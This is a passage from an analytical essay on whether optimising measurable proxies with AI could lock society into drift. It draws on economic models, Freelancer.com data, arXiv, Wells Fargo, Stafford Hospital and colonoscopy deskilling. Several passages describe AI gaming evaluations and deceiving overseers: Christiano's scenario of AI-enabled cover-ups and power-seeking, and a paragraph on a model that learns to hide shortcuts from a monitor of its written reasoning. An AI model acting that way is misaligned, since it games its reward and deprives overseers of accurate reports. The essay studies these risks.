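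Supporters of the permanence view also disagree about how much solving alignment would help. In a later remark, which a commenter quoted under his essay, Christiano said that misaligned AI seeking power was the main way the problem would become locked in. On that account, solving alignment would remove most of the danger. Kulveit and colleagues deny this. They think society can drift from human interests even if every AI system faithfully does the task its operators gave it, because the operators follow bad incentives.

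### Replacing the systems later

*Premise 6 (a forecast): By the time people try to replace the systems, they can no longer do it.*

In 2021, Ngo pressed Christiano on why, if AI systems had pulled society toward easily measured goals, people could not keep working on alignment and switch to better systems once they had them. Ngo suggested that the existing systems might not allow it, since a replacement would interfere with their operation.

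Christiano replied that people might keep working on the problem and keep failing. Alignment may be very hard, or even impossible, and money might not help much, since a billion dollars a year could produce a lot of irrelevant work. He also expected change to accelerate so sharply that people might not invest seriously until five or ten years before AI transformed everything. When they tried to replace the systems, they might fail obviously and abruptly. Or everything might look fine to them because they had permanently lost the ability to perceive or affect what was happening.

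Much of this answer describes delay. If a society has worked on alignment for twenty years without success, but could still replace its AI systems if it succeeded tomorrow, it can still choose again. Only the last part of the answer, in which people try to replace the systems and cannot, or no longer see any reason to try, supports the permanence view.

The two then identified a more specific disagreement, about how well people can evaluate AIs. Training an AI takes an enormous number of judgements, so people can put only a little effort into each. They can put far more into evaluating an AI that is already in use, and Ngo imagined academic disciplines with thousands of people studying the effects of the most powerful systems for years. An AI that had never trained against those evaluations would have had little chance to learn how to fool them. The evaluations would therefore serve as an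 audit measure, and if Ngo is right, people are much more likely to recognise failure than Christiano's scenario suggests.

Christiano expected the difference between training and evaluation to be smaller. Developers want systems that pass the expensive evaluations, so they will try to train for them, and he thought it quite realistic to collect ten thousand examples of year-long plans to learn from. Evaluations may also be unable, for a long time, to distinguish an AI that does whatever people would rate highly from one that does what they want. Ngo answered that trial and error over years has only a weak effect because it is so slow. He added that an AI in training receives human instructions long before it is any good at deceiving people, so it has a chance to learn to follow them sincerely.

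They did not settle the matter. Christiano said that with pessimists he argued that the chance of getting a well-meaning AI, if people really tried, was at least 25% or 50%, and that with optimists he was happy to argue that it was at most 50% or 75%. The disagreement does suggest that institutions could control one factor, which is whether a few evaluations are kept out of training. Ngo's safeguard lasts only while they are, because a company that retrains its AI every time an outside evaluation finds a fault gradually turns that evaluation into another proxy.

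Ngo withdrew part of the original criticism. He had thought the scenario was about narrow AI, without general reasoning, and had argued that such systems could never manage months of extortion or a cover-up of police failures. Christiano said he had intended no such restriction. Ngo then removed the section from one version of his essay, but kept it in another along with the exchange, and wrote that he was much more sympathetic to the argument as he now understood it. Christiano thought it quite likely that his story was unrealistic in many ways. The question about replacement still applies, because it concerns general AI as much as narrow AI.

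### What AI progress has overtaken

Grue_slinky's other main objection in 2019 was that there was little sign of the scenario unfolding, even though companies had already deployed a good deal of machine learning. One commenter conceded that AI then had only a very minor economic impact. Other readers saw plenty of evidence. In a comment on Christiano's essay, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz wondered whether it simply described current events.

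AI's impact is no longer minor, and researchers can now look directly for evidence of drift. *Who's in Charge?* examines real chatbot use for signs that it leaves people with distorted perceptions of reality or value judgements that are not authentically their own. These are harms to individual users, and the study calls the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe more permanent, structural and pervasive. Such evidence has begun to accumulate, but nobody has yet shown that AI has made a drift impossible to correct.

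AI agents now carry out long and varied work, so progress has also overtaken Ngo's doubts about whether AI trained on easily measured feedback could reason generally and plan over long periods. But Ngo expected developers to train AI to follow a wide range of instructions, including vague ones, and to rely on it to follow new instructions in the same spirit. Today's systems do this to a considerable degree. AI has therefore gained some ability to pursue goals that people can describe but not measure, along with the capability that makes a large-scale cover-up conceivable.

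### Clarke's precedents

Clarke looked for cases in which the five mechanisms had already produced lock-in, and chose three.

The oldest analogy is the adoption of farming. Farmers arguably lived worse than hunter-gatherers, with more epidemics, harder physical labour and a poorer diet, though researchers dispute some of the skeletal evidence. But farming communities grew larger and drove out or destroyed their neighbours, so each community had a reason to take up farming. After some generations, a farming people could no longer feed itself by hunting and had probably forgotten how. The analogy illustrates competition and deskilling well, and it shows that a change which makes most people worse off can last for thousands of years. But it fits proxy drift poorly, because no early farmers were trying to raise a number that stood in for a good life, and none could have compared the two ways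 of living across a continent and organised a return.

In climate change the proxy is profit, which electricity companies pursue by burning fossil fuels while the harm falls on everybody. Clarke finds three of the mechanisms in this case. Each company loses business if it stops alone, five oil companies have spent €251 million since 2010 on lobbying the European Union, and scientists did not reach a consensus on the human contribution until the 1990s. But the damage becomes permanent through physical changes in the climate. The warming would remain even if a society replaced every power station, whereas replacing its AI systems might allow it to recover fully. Clarke also suggests that if the effects of climate change had appeared faster, people might have done more to prevent them, so slow change gives people longer to respond but less motivation. Clarke still thinks fast change is probably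 worse on balance, because institutions move slowly even once people are alarmed.

Clarke considers the colonisation of New Zealand a fairly close analogy to Christiano's scenario, and Shah agreed that he would expect such a failure to happen in a similar way. In 1769 the Māori were the only people in the country. They welcomed most early British visitors and gained from trading with them. Guns were so valuable in war that no tribe could safely refuse to trade, and tribes without them suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of New Zealand for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars, and by 1872 they had a large share of control over the country's future.

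The resemblance is in the order of events. Each step benefited the tribe that took it, the gains were real at first, and by the time the danger was obvious the Māori had lost much of their power to respond. But the British had their own aims, backed by an empire, and they wanted the land. New Zealand is therefore a better precedent for AI systems that seek influence than for systems that only raise the measure people give them. It supports Christiano's later remark about power-seeking more than the idea that proxies alone could lock a society in.

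Another weakness is that Clarke chose all three cases because they ended in lock-in. They therefore show that the mechanisms can produce lock-in, but not how often they do. Clarke calls the evidence far from decisive and suggests that future work look for cases where the same mechanisms were present but lock-in did not follow.

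## Whether gamed measures lose their influence unaided

The farmers, power companies and Māori tribes in Clarke's precedents could have escaped only by acting together. People who rely on a bad measure can sometimes escape alone, by paying less attention to it. An employer who finds that polished cover letters no longer indicate good workers can stop reading them. Applicants then have less reason to polish their letters. On this argument, gaming limits itself because it makes a measure less informative, which leads people to rely on it less and reduces the benefit of gaming it.

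This would considerably strengthen the recoverable-cost view, because a single user can easily meet all four conditions of correction. The employer notices the failure after a few bad hires, uses references or a trial task instead, needs nobody's permission and loses little by switching.

### How far trust falls

*Muddled Information*, by the economists Frankel and Kartik (2019), models people who differ in two ways. One is their "natural action", what they would do if nobody were judging them, such as the score a student would get without coaching. The other is their gaming ability, or how easily they can raise the signal they are judged on. Observers see only the combined result, so a high score may belong to a good student or a well-coached one. As the stakes rise, the signal reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

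In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, faking was equally hard for every applicant, so the lender could subtract the inflation. Here the difficulty varies from person to person, so subtracting the average inflation still leaves an error for each of them.

A simple version needs only two quantities. Suppose that students' quality has a variance of 1, and that users put a weight b on the score, so that each extra point earns a student b points of reward. Gaming adds noise in proportion to b, which gives the noise a variance of cb². The number c is larger when gaming is easier or when people differ more in their ability to do it. If gaming ability is unrelated to quality, the best weight for users is the share of the score's variance that comes from quality:

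b = 1/(1 + cb²)

The weight appears on both sides of the equation because trusting the score encourages gaming, which makes the score less trustworthy. Without gaming, the weight b is 1. It settles near 0.68 when c = 1 and near 0.39 when c = 10.

Falling trust therefore limits the drift. If users still trusted the score fully at c = 10, the noise would have a variance of 10, but at the lower weight the variance is only about 1.5. That is still more than three times the variance at c = 1, so easier gaming leads to more gaming even after users have cut their trust. The weight never reaches zero, because if everyone ignored the score, nobody would bother to game it and it would become worth using again. Even at c = 1,000 the weight is about 0.10.

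The weight is not certain to settle unless users adjust gradually. If they instead reset it every year to fit the previous year's data, starting from full trust, the outcome depends on c. With c = 1, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and approaches 0.68. With c = 10, it eventually alternates between about 0.89 and 0.11, as users trust the score too much one year and too little the next.

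Even the weight that users settle on is higher than the one that would serve them best. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) showed that with c = 1, users would do better with a weight of 0.59 than with 0.68, because the drop in gaming outweighs the information they ignore. Their average squared error would fall from 0.32 to 0.29. But the score is more reliable at 0.59, so each user would then want to raise the weight to 0.74. A college that kept its weight low while its rivals did not would be at a disadvantage, so Frankel and Kartik see a possible case for government intervention. New users add to the problem by raising the stakes. If employers start to look at a test that colleges already use, the colleges may learn less from it.

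In this model, users trust the proxy less only when it gives them less information. If everybody is equally good at gaming, c is zero and the weight stays at 1. Everybody still games, so the proxy rises for everyone and users respond by requiring higher scores. John and colleagues think this is what inflated school grades, and they expect the same inflation wherever people gain by beating one another rather than by reaching a fixed standard. Colleges have no reason to stop using inflated grades that still rank students correctly, even if students now spend their evenings working to raise their marks when they could be reading. The users in Frankel and Kartik's model care only about accuracy, and the model leaves out the harm gaming does to everybody else.

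### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested part of the argument in *Making Talk Cheap*, using data from Freelancer.com, a marketplace where workers send a short written proposal with each bid for a job. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024 and the 2.7 million applications they drew. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score about 1.6 million of the proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely each one fitted the advertised job.

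Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, tailoring a proposal took time, and workers who spent that time were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Employers could not see the effort, but they could see the tailoring and rewarded it. A proposal tailored one standard deviation better helped a worker as much as lowering the bid by $25.67, when bids averaged about $149.

Tailoring a proposal then became almost effortless. In April 2023 Freelancer.com introduced its own tool that wrote proposals with one click, and employers could not tell who had used it. Proposals from the tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Those that workers spent longer on scored lower. Tailoring also stopped predicting whether the worker would do the job well.

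Employers began to discount tailored proposals soon after ChatGPT appeared, and discounted them more once the platform had its own tool. By the spring and summer of 2024, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored was worth only $14.85 more to them. Trust in tailoring fell without any campaign or reform, but it may not have fallen far enough, since employers were still paying for a quality that no longer predicted good work. Applicants also kept gaming the measure, and average scores continued to rise after employers had begun to discount them, presumably because the effort of tailoring a proposal had fallen even further than the reward.

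To find out who loses when such a signal fails, Galdin and Silbert estimated a model of the market from pre-ChatGPT data, then simulated it without proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they could not compete by bidding less. Employers had little else by which to judge ability, since reputation and other visible characteristics accounted for only about 3% of the differences in it. Average wages fell by 5%.

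Employers gained slightly, by less than 1%, because lower wages more than made up for worse hires. The simulation is an extreme case, since real employers still gave proposals some weight, and it deliberately leaves out AI's other effects, such as making programmers more productive. But it points to a weakness in the self-limiting argument. Employers decide how to hire, and they had almost no reason to pay for a better signal, while the able workers who badly needed one had no say. A measure can therefore lose much of its influence without anyone replacing it with a better one.

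### arXiv's limit on submissions

Some institutions have to deal with gaming before trust in the measure has had time to adjust. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth describes a university department that tries to maximise its number of publications. At first its research improves too, but its time is limited, and eventually it floods journals with variations of the same paper, which AI makes much easier.

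arXiv is a server where scientists post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. On October 1, 2026 it limited every submitter to two papers a month. Until recently, as Boboris explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv's announcement of the limit, there was a practical ceiling on how fast anyone could produce papers, and volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few people well above it. AI has raised that ceiling. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

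This is a different kind of check from falling trust. John and colleagues include publication metrics among the proxies that universities and funders use for good research, and a limit at arXiv does not change how much they reward a long list of papers. Universities and funders also do not deal with most of the consequences. The September submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators, who have no control over academic hiring.

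The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get round it by taking turns submitting. It may also stop good work. Avasthi (2026) objected that arXiv had based the limit on its moderators' time rather than on how much science people were doing, and that even rejected papers count toward it. Avasthi argued that a researcher with AI tools can now go from a question to a result in days. If so, some of the growth since 2024 is real research rather than drift.

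Submissions rose again in the first month of the limit, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 4% more than in September. One month is too short to judge the policy, and submissions might have risen faster without it.

### When users go on trusting a bad measure

John and colleagues propose as a general rule that a proxy's drift from its goal stays limited when the regulator is also under pressure. A company that rewards its staff for the wrong things, for example, loses business to better-run competitors, so it either changes the rewards or shrinks. Regulators under little pressure, which in their view include some social institutions, can let a proxy fail badly for a long time. They also suggest that a lasting failure may be a sign that the regulator is under little pressure.

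The employers on Freelancer.com fit this rule. Worse hires would have hurt them, but cheaper labour made up for it, so they could carry on much as before. Universities that count papers are under even less pressure to change if other people sort the good papers from the bad.

But pressure on the regulator helps only if it is pressure to achieve the goal itself. As John and colleagues point out, a regulator in one system is often an agent in another. An education minister whom voters judge by national test results, for example, is under heavy pressure to raise scores and would not welcome a report that schools are gaming the test. Similarly, Soviet managers and the planners above them both gained from inflated output figures. When the users of a measure benefit from good results, they have a reason to keep vouching for it in public, whatever they believe in private.

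Users who want accuracy can still fail to notice that a measure has decayed. In Frankel and Kartik's model, users know how closely the signal follows quality. In practice, they can know this only by observing quality separately in at least some cases, which is what an audit measure is for. Employers on Freelancer.com get this check almost automatically, because they usually find out within days whether the program they paid for works. A college may wait years to learn whether the students it admitted were well prepared, and it never learns how the students it rejected would have done.

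Suppose users never learn about the gaming and keep the weight at 1. With c = 1, their average squared error is 1, the same as if they ignored the score and treated every student as average. With c = 10, the error is 10, so they would do far better to ignore the score.

Attempts to suppress gaming can also hide it. If a developer penalises an AI model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. A supervisor who read only the written reasoning would think the problem was shrinking, and would probably trust that reasoning more as it became less reliable.

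## Correction after a scandal: Wells Fargo and Mid Staffordshire

Sometimes an institution learns that people are gaming a measure and keeps it anyway. Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had good evidence by 2004 that branch staff were cheating to meet their sales targets, but it kept the targets until 2016. In the English town of Stafford, hospital managers concentrated on waiting times and the budget while patients on the wards went without basic care. Staff raised the alarm in both places, but neither institution responded seriously until outsiders forced it to.

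### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Wells Fargo wanted customers who would bring it more business and stay a long time. Its proxy was the number of products per household, counting each checking account, savings account, credit card and so on. Executives urged staff toward the "Great 8", an average of eight. In October 2013 the bank reported 6.15, which the Los Angeles Times (2013) put at nearly four times the industry average.

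Wells Fargo set daily quotas for its branches and kept raising its sales goals for years. The bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which presents the findings of four independent directors assisted by a law firm, found that senior managers often expected only half the regions to meet the plan. Unwanted accounts from one year also counted in the baseline for the next. Suppose a branch sold 1,000 products last year, but customers wanted only 800 of them. If the target rises by 10% and demand stays the same, the branch now has to sell 300 unwanted products, up from 200. Some employees met their quotas by opening accounts without telling the customer, ordering credit cards nobody had requested and forging signatures.

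The bank's internal investigators noticed an increase in such cases in 2002, and in August 2004 one of their managers wrote a report on "gaming". The investigators had recorded 63 cases in 2000 and expected 680 in 2004. Staff felt they could not meet their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs. Two other banks had greatly reduced dismissals of this kind by revising their sales schemes, and the manager recommended that Wells Fargo consider lowering or ending its goals.

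Twelve years before the bank acted, it had a diagnosis and an alternative that competitors had tried. The report went to the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and several others, but the directors found no evidence that anyone passed its recommendations further up. A memo that December to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, left them out. Tolstedt credited the sales model with the bank's success and resisted changing it as long as she was in charge.

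Wells Fargo did start to check the quality of its sales by tracking the share of new accounts that customers put money into, since people seldom fund an account they do not want. This share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, so the check was detecting the problem. But the bank also tied rewards to it. From 2010 district managers could lose pay if too few accounts were funded, and bankers needed funded accounts to earn credit for their sales. Some employees responded by briefly moving a customer's own money into the unwanted account. Others entered false phone numbers so that the bank could not reach unhappy customers for its satisfaction survey. The chief executive, John Stumpf, was reassured by good survey results.

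The number of firings also reassured Stumpf. When he learned in 2013 that the bank was dismissing about 1% of branch banking staff each year for sales violations, he concluded that the other 99% were behaving properly. But the 1% included only the people the bank had caught, and the bank dismissed another 1% every year.

Federal regulators also had warnings. In January 2010 examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked Tolstedt about 700 whistleblower complaints of gaming, and she replied that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints. The agency later admitted in its *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) that the examiners did not look for the cause. In January 2014, after newspapers had exposed the cheating, the examiners wrote to the bank that they had found nothing in its bonus scheme that would encourage aggressive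 selling.

It is less clear what the board knew. The directors wrote that nobody had identified sales practices to them as a noteworthy risk before 2014. The regulator's reviewers found that since 2005 the board had regularly received reports in which sales violations were the largest category of internal complaints. Both accounts could be true, because these figures appeared in long quarterly packages alongside embezzlement and expense fraud. But the directors were judging their own board. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called such investigations only nominally independent and noted that a leading adviser to shareholders had recommended voting against all four investigators.

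### From the newspaper to the asset cap

In October 2013 a fired branch employee contacted the *Los Angeles Times*. Scott Reckard, a reporter there, eventually interviewed 35 current and former employees in nine states and obtained internal sales reports and emails. He found customers willing to be named. Bette Hirsh Levy, a retiree, discovered that an employee had approved her for an $8,200 line of credit without asking her. David Douglas alleged in a lawsuit that bank staff had opened accounts in his name and used their own addresses to hide them, and he found out from his credit report.

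The bank at first responded partly by monitoring employees less closely. In December 2013 two executives paused the monitoring that had uncovered the cheating in Los Angeles. They later testified that they did not want to keep firing people without understanding why they cheated. Monitoring resumed in July 2014 with looser thresholds, according to American Banker. Roughly 30,000 employees a month showed a warning sign of moving customers' money into unauthorised accounts, but the bank reviewed only the most extreme cases.

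Weaker monitoring may explain some of the fall in dismissals and resignations over sales violations, from 447 in the last quarter of 2013 to 162 in the first quarter of 2016. But the bank had also lowered its goals somewhat, and a later review of account records, which did not depend on the monitoring, also found fewer suspicious transfers. Publicity probably reduced the cheating while the targets were still in place.

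The Los Angeles city attorney sued Wells Fargo in May 2015. Later that month, managers told the board's risk committee that an investigation had led to 230 dismissals. The committee had asked for the full total, but someone had removed it from the presentation. The full total was 1,229 departures in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014.

On September 8, 2016, Wells Fargo settled with Los Angeles and two federal agencies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2016) listed 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit card applications that customers might not have authorised. The bank had fired about 5,300 people for improper sales since 2011. It paid $185 million in penalties, with $100 million going to the bureau, $50 million to Los Angeles and $35 million to the bank's main regulator (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2016). Five days after the settlement, the bank announced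 that it would end product sales goals on October 1. It raised the share of base pay in branch employees' earnings and linked bonuses to customer service. It also began emailing customers whenever a branch opened an account in their name, which lets them object immediately if they did not authorise it.

Dropping the targets took less than a month, but repairing the bank's ability to supervise itself took much longer. In February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its governance and risk management (Federal Reserve, *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, 2018). The order capped Wells Fargo's assets at $1.95 trillion, which the company expected to reduce that year's profit by $300 million to $400 million (Schroeder and LaCapra, *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*, 2018). The Federal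 Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025) and ended the rest of the order in March 2026, describing repairs that had "spanned nearly a decade" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

### Stafford Hospital

The Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran Stafford Hospital, was trying to become a foundation trust, a status that gave successful NHS hospitals more independence. To qualify, it needed sound finances and good results on national targets. In 2006–07 it set out to save £10 million, about 8% of its turnover, and cut more than 150 posts. It also had to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of its emergency patients within four hours.

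Inspectors from the Healthcare Commission later found that doctors had left seriously ill patients in order to treat people with minor complaints who were about to exceed the four-hour waiting limit. On some wards, patients went without food, water, pain relief or help to reach the toilet. Some of this was gaming the target, but much of it was neglect, because the trust had saved money on nurses and no target measured the care they gave.

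There were plenty of warnings. In 2004 the trust fell from three stars to none in the government's hospital ratings. In January 2007 the Royal College of Surgeons described the trust's surgical department as dysfunctional, and that October a nurse, Helene Donnelly, reported that colleagues were falsifying emergency waiting times. Meanwhile the regional health authority and the health department examined the trust's application for foundation status. Local scrutiny committees and patient groups found no systemic failings, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry*. The trust gained foundation status in February 2008.

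By then two kinds of outside evidence were accumulating. In April 2007 Dr Foster, a health information company, published figures showing unusually high mortality at the trust. That November Julie Bailey's mother died in the hospital after weeks of poor care, and Bailey founded a group of relatives called Cure the NHS. The Healthcare Commission opened an investigation in March 2008 and published damning findings a year later. Robert Francis, a barrister, then led two inquiries. The first, which reported in 2010, covered patient care. The second examined why regulators and health authorities had missed the problem. *Robert Francis QC's statement on publication of the Public Inquiry Report* (Francis, 2013) counted over 250 witnesses and more than a million pages of documents. Francis attributed the discovery partly to the mortality figures but mostly to the relatives' persistent complaints.

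### What the mortality figures prove

Dr Foster's figure compares the deaths in a hospital with the deaths to be expected if its patients had died at the national rate for people of similar age, illness and circumstances:

mortality ratio = 100 × observed deaths / expected deaths

Mid Staffordshire's mortality ratio for 2005–06 was 127, meaning 27% more deaths than expected. The trust's managers blamed poor record-keeping. This was plausible, because the number of expected deaths depends on how a hospital's own clerks record each patient's condition. Suppose a hospital has 1,270 deaths and its records imply 1,000 expected deaths. If the clerks missed enough serious illnesses that the expected number should be 1,100, the true ratio is about 115, and the excess falls from 270 deaths to 170. A hospital can also lower its ratio without improving care by recording more of its dying patients as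 palliative cases.

Researchers at the University of Birmingham, commissioned by the regional health authority, argued that the method was biased. Brian Jarman, who developed the ratio, defended it as a signal for further investigation. Newspapers went further than either, treating the gap between observed and expected deaths as a count of victims. Full Fact's *First, do no harm* (2013) recorded that the claim of "up to 1200 deaths" was in wide circulation by February 2013. Francis had concluded in 2010 that it would be unsafe to infer any particular number of avoidable deaths from the ratio. Even a perfectly adjusted ratio cannot show which patients would have lived with better care, and some hospitals will always have above-average ratios.

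The mortality ratio did, however, give inspectors a useful reason to investigate. It worked as an audit measure, as a test without rewards can for schools, because in 2007 the trust's income and its managers' careers depended much more on waiting times and the budget. The inspectors were not satisfied with the record-keeping explanation, so they went to the hospital, read patients' notes and talked to relatives. Their case against the trust is based on what they found there, and it would hold even if every mortality figure were wrong.

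### How long correction took

| | Wells Fargo | Mid Staffordshire |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 2002 | 2004 |
| Outside evidence published | October 2013 | April 2007 |
| Official findings | September 2016 | March 2009 |
| Change to the targets | October 2016 | June 2010 (partial) |

On these dates, correction took about fourteen years at the bank and six at the hospital. Most of the difference arose before any outside evidence appeared. After that, the targets took roughly three years to change in both cases.

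The dates involve some judgement. The bank's delay was twelve years if counted from the 2004 report, which identified the cause. At Stafford, the lost stars were a weaker warning, and the 2010 change had causes besides the scandal, since the incoming government had campaigned against central targets. Both cases became famous, so their delays may be longer than usual. The two banks in the 2004 report revised their sales schemes without a comparable scandal, and nobody knows how many other institutions have done the same, or how many are still hiding a failure.

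### The targets that came back

In June 2010, the new government announced the second Francis inquiry and reduced the four-hour requirement from 98% of emergency patients to 95%. It also dropped the 48-hour target for GP appointments and stopped managing hospitals centrally against an 18-week limit on waits for planned treatment.

The 18-week limit soon returned in a different form. The old version counted only patients who had been treated, so a hospital could protect its score by not treating anyone who had already waited too long. From 2012 hospitals also had to keep 92% of the people still waiting within the limit, which closed the loophole.

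The second Francis report made 290 recommendations and called for a change of culture. It did not blame any one individual or organisation, as ITV News' *Key recommendations of NHS Mid Staffordshire public inquiry* (2013) noted. Targets survived, partly because patients care about how long they wait and waits had fallen a great deal while the targets were in force.

Public rankings returned too. The star ratings ended in 2005, but in September 2025 the health minister Karin Smyth (2025) presented new league tables of NHS trusts to Parliament. The measures scored include waits for operations and emergency care. NHS Providers, which represents the trusts, describes the measures as mainly short-term and operational, with a "financial override" that limits the rating of trusts in deficit. Leading trusts may gain more freedom, according to NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework*. The West Bridgford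 Wire reported that managers of persistently failing trusts could lose pay. Mid Staffordshire's managers had faced a similar combination of waiting times, finances and the promise of independence.

The tables also rank trusts by their average score, on a scale where 1 is best and 4 is worst. A trust that scored 1 on eight measures and 4 on two measures of safety would average 1.6 and rank above a trust that scored 2 on everything. The NHS Confederation (2025), another body that represents health organisations, warned that tables without context could mislead the public. NHS England was still publishing the tables in September 2026.

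The NHS has not necessarily forgotten Stafford. Patients' experience now counts toward a trust's ranking, which it hardly did in 2007, and the government publishes warnings about what an average can hide. But patient feedback stops being an audit measure once it affects a manager's pay. Wells Fargo's staff started falsifying phone numbers once customer surveys mattered to them.

### Harms that do not become scandals

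Wells Fargo's customers lost little money to the suspect accounts and cards. They paid about $2.4 million in fees, and the 2016 penalties were 77 times as large. The directors' consultants also calculated that removing every suspect account would have lowered products per household by at most 0.04 in any quarter. The fraud therefore explains almost none of the bank's lead over its competitors. Accounts that customers had agreed to but did not need were probably a much larger part of the drift, and on their own they might never have led to a penalty.

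The scandal arose because the wrongdoing was clear. Levy could point to a line of credit and say she had never asked for it. A former manager told Reckard about a homeless woman whom employees had talked into opening six accounts, with fees of $39 a month. That was arguably worse than Levy's case, but the woman had agreed to the accounts. The manager reported it and never heard of any action.

A victim also needs a record that the institution cannot alter or file away. Douglas had his credit report, and the relatives in Stafford had what they had seen at the bedside. The bank had far more evidence in its own files than any customer had, but for years it responded only by dismissing more employees. Finally, somebody has to be able and willing to punish the institution. The bank's main regulator had that power in 2010 but did not use it. The city attorney, who had no part in the bank's routine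 supervision, sued within eighteen months of Reckard's investigation.

Many slow harms involve no forgery, have no clear date, and leave no unaffected group for comparison. A pupil who spent ten years on short reading passages cannot show that she would otherwise have loved novels. If every school taught the same way, there are no differently taught pupils to compare her with, and her parents may have had the same schooling and think it normal. The view that the drift would be permanent is mostly about harms like this, so the eventual corrections at Wells Fargo and Stafford offer only limited reassurance.

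AI could also remove some of the witnesses. Reckard's investigation began with an employee the bank had fired and depended on dozens of others who disliked what they had to do. If software had sold the accounts, there would have been fewer people to call a newspaper. The software's logs might have recorded every sale in more detail than any employee could remember, but they would have helped only if someone outside the bank could read them.

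## Whether people keep the expertise to see that a proxy has failed

The inspectors who went to Stafford Hospital could read patients' notes and tell that the care had been bad, so they did not have to take its mortality figures on trust. Such records help only people who can judge the work without relying on the measure that the institution rewards.

People can recognize some failures without expertise, but not others. Relatives in Stafford needed no medical training to see that a patient had gone without water, but it took the Royal College of Surgeons to see that the surgical department was dysfunctional. Similarly, a parent may be unable to tell whether a child who passes every reading test reads well.

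A society that lost its expert judges would lose two of the four conditions of correction at once. Suppose a ministry suspects that its multiple-choice reading test has failed and wants pupils to write essays instead. It needs teachers who can recognise a good essay, both to check whether the test has failed and to mark the essays that replace it.

Deskilling can happen when practitioners get out of practice, novices never learn, or an institution stops training anyone. Reversing it could take anywhere from a few months to a few decades.

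### Getting out of practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by to take over if something went wrong. Manual skills and the ability to recall knowledge quickly both deteriorate without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a screen may be a beginner again. When the operator does have to take over, the plant is probably behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual. If the readings swing after an adjustment, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant has a fault or the adjustment was clumsy.

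Researchers have looked for the same effect in colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box around anything suspicious in the video. A standard measure of an endoscopist's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. This is a fairly good proxy for preventing cancer, since higher detection rates are associated with fewer later cancers and deaths.

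In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They compared examinations the doctors did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the loss could be slight. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the study compared two short periods in a single country, and that the season, a longer trend or a different mix of patients might explain the difference.

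In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors did so in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's results without AI changed significantly between the first period and the last.

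Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear over time once doctors stop using AI. If so, it disappears quickly, because the experienced doctors' last set of examinations came on average about four months after the set with AI.

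But the Norwegian experts may not have lost any skill that they needed to recover. AI had not raised their detection rate, so perhaps they never depended on it. The trial could also have missed a real loss, since its confidence interval for this group includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Okumura and colleagues also found that unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, but they followed doctors for three years, and the doctors might have improved over that time anyway.

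Getting back into practice therefore probably takes months, if somebody notices the need. Researchers found the Polish decline only because the hospitals still did some colonoscopies without AI and recorded the results. Such records of unaided skill can give an early warning.

Practitioners may not notice that they have lost expertise. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) compared 111 people who had an AI assistant for one round of a board game with 100 who did not. The assisted players did better in that round, holding an average of 27.3 of 64 discs compared with 21.5. They had no reliable advantage when they later played without AI, but they rated their success in that later play higher than the other group rated theirs. Those who had done best with AI tended to do worse alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study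 using logic puzzles, people similarly did worse without AI than their performance with it suggested.

### Novices who never learn

The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the systems of the time were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would not have. Operators build this knowledge by trying things and seeing whether they work. People who only hear the theory in a classroom probably understand little of it and soon forget it.

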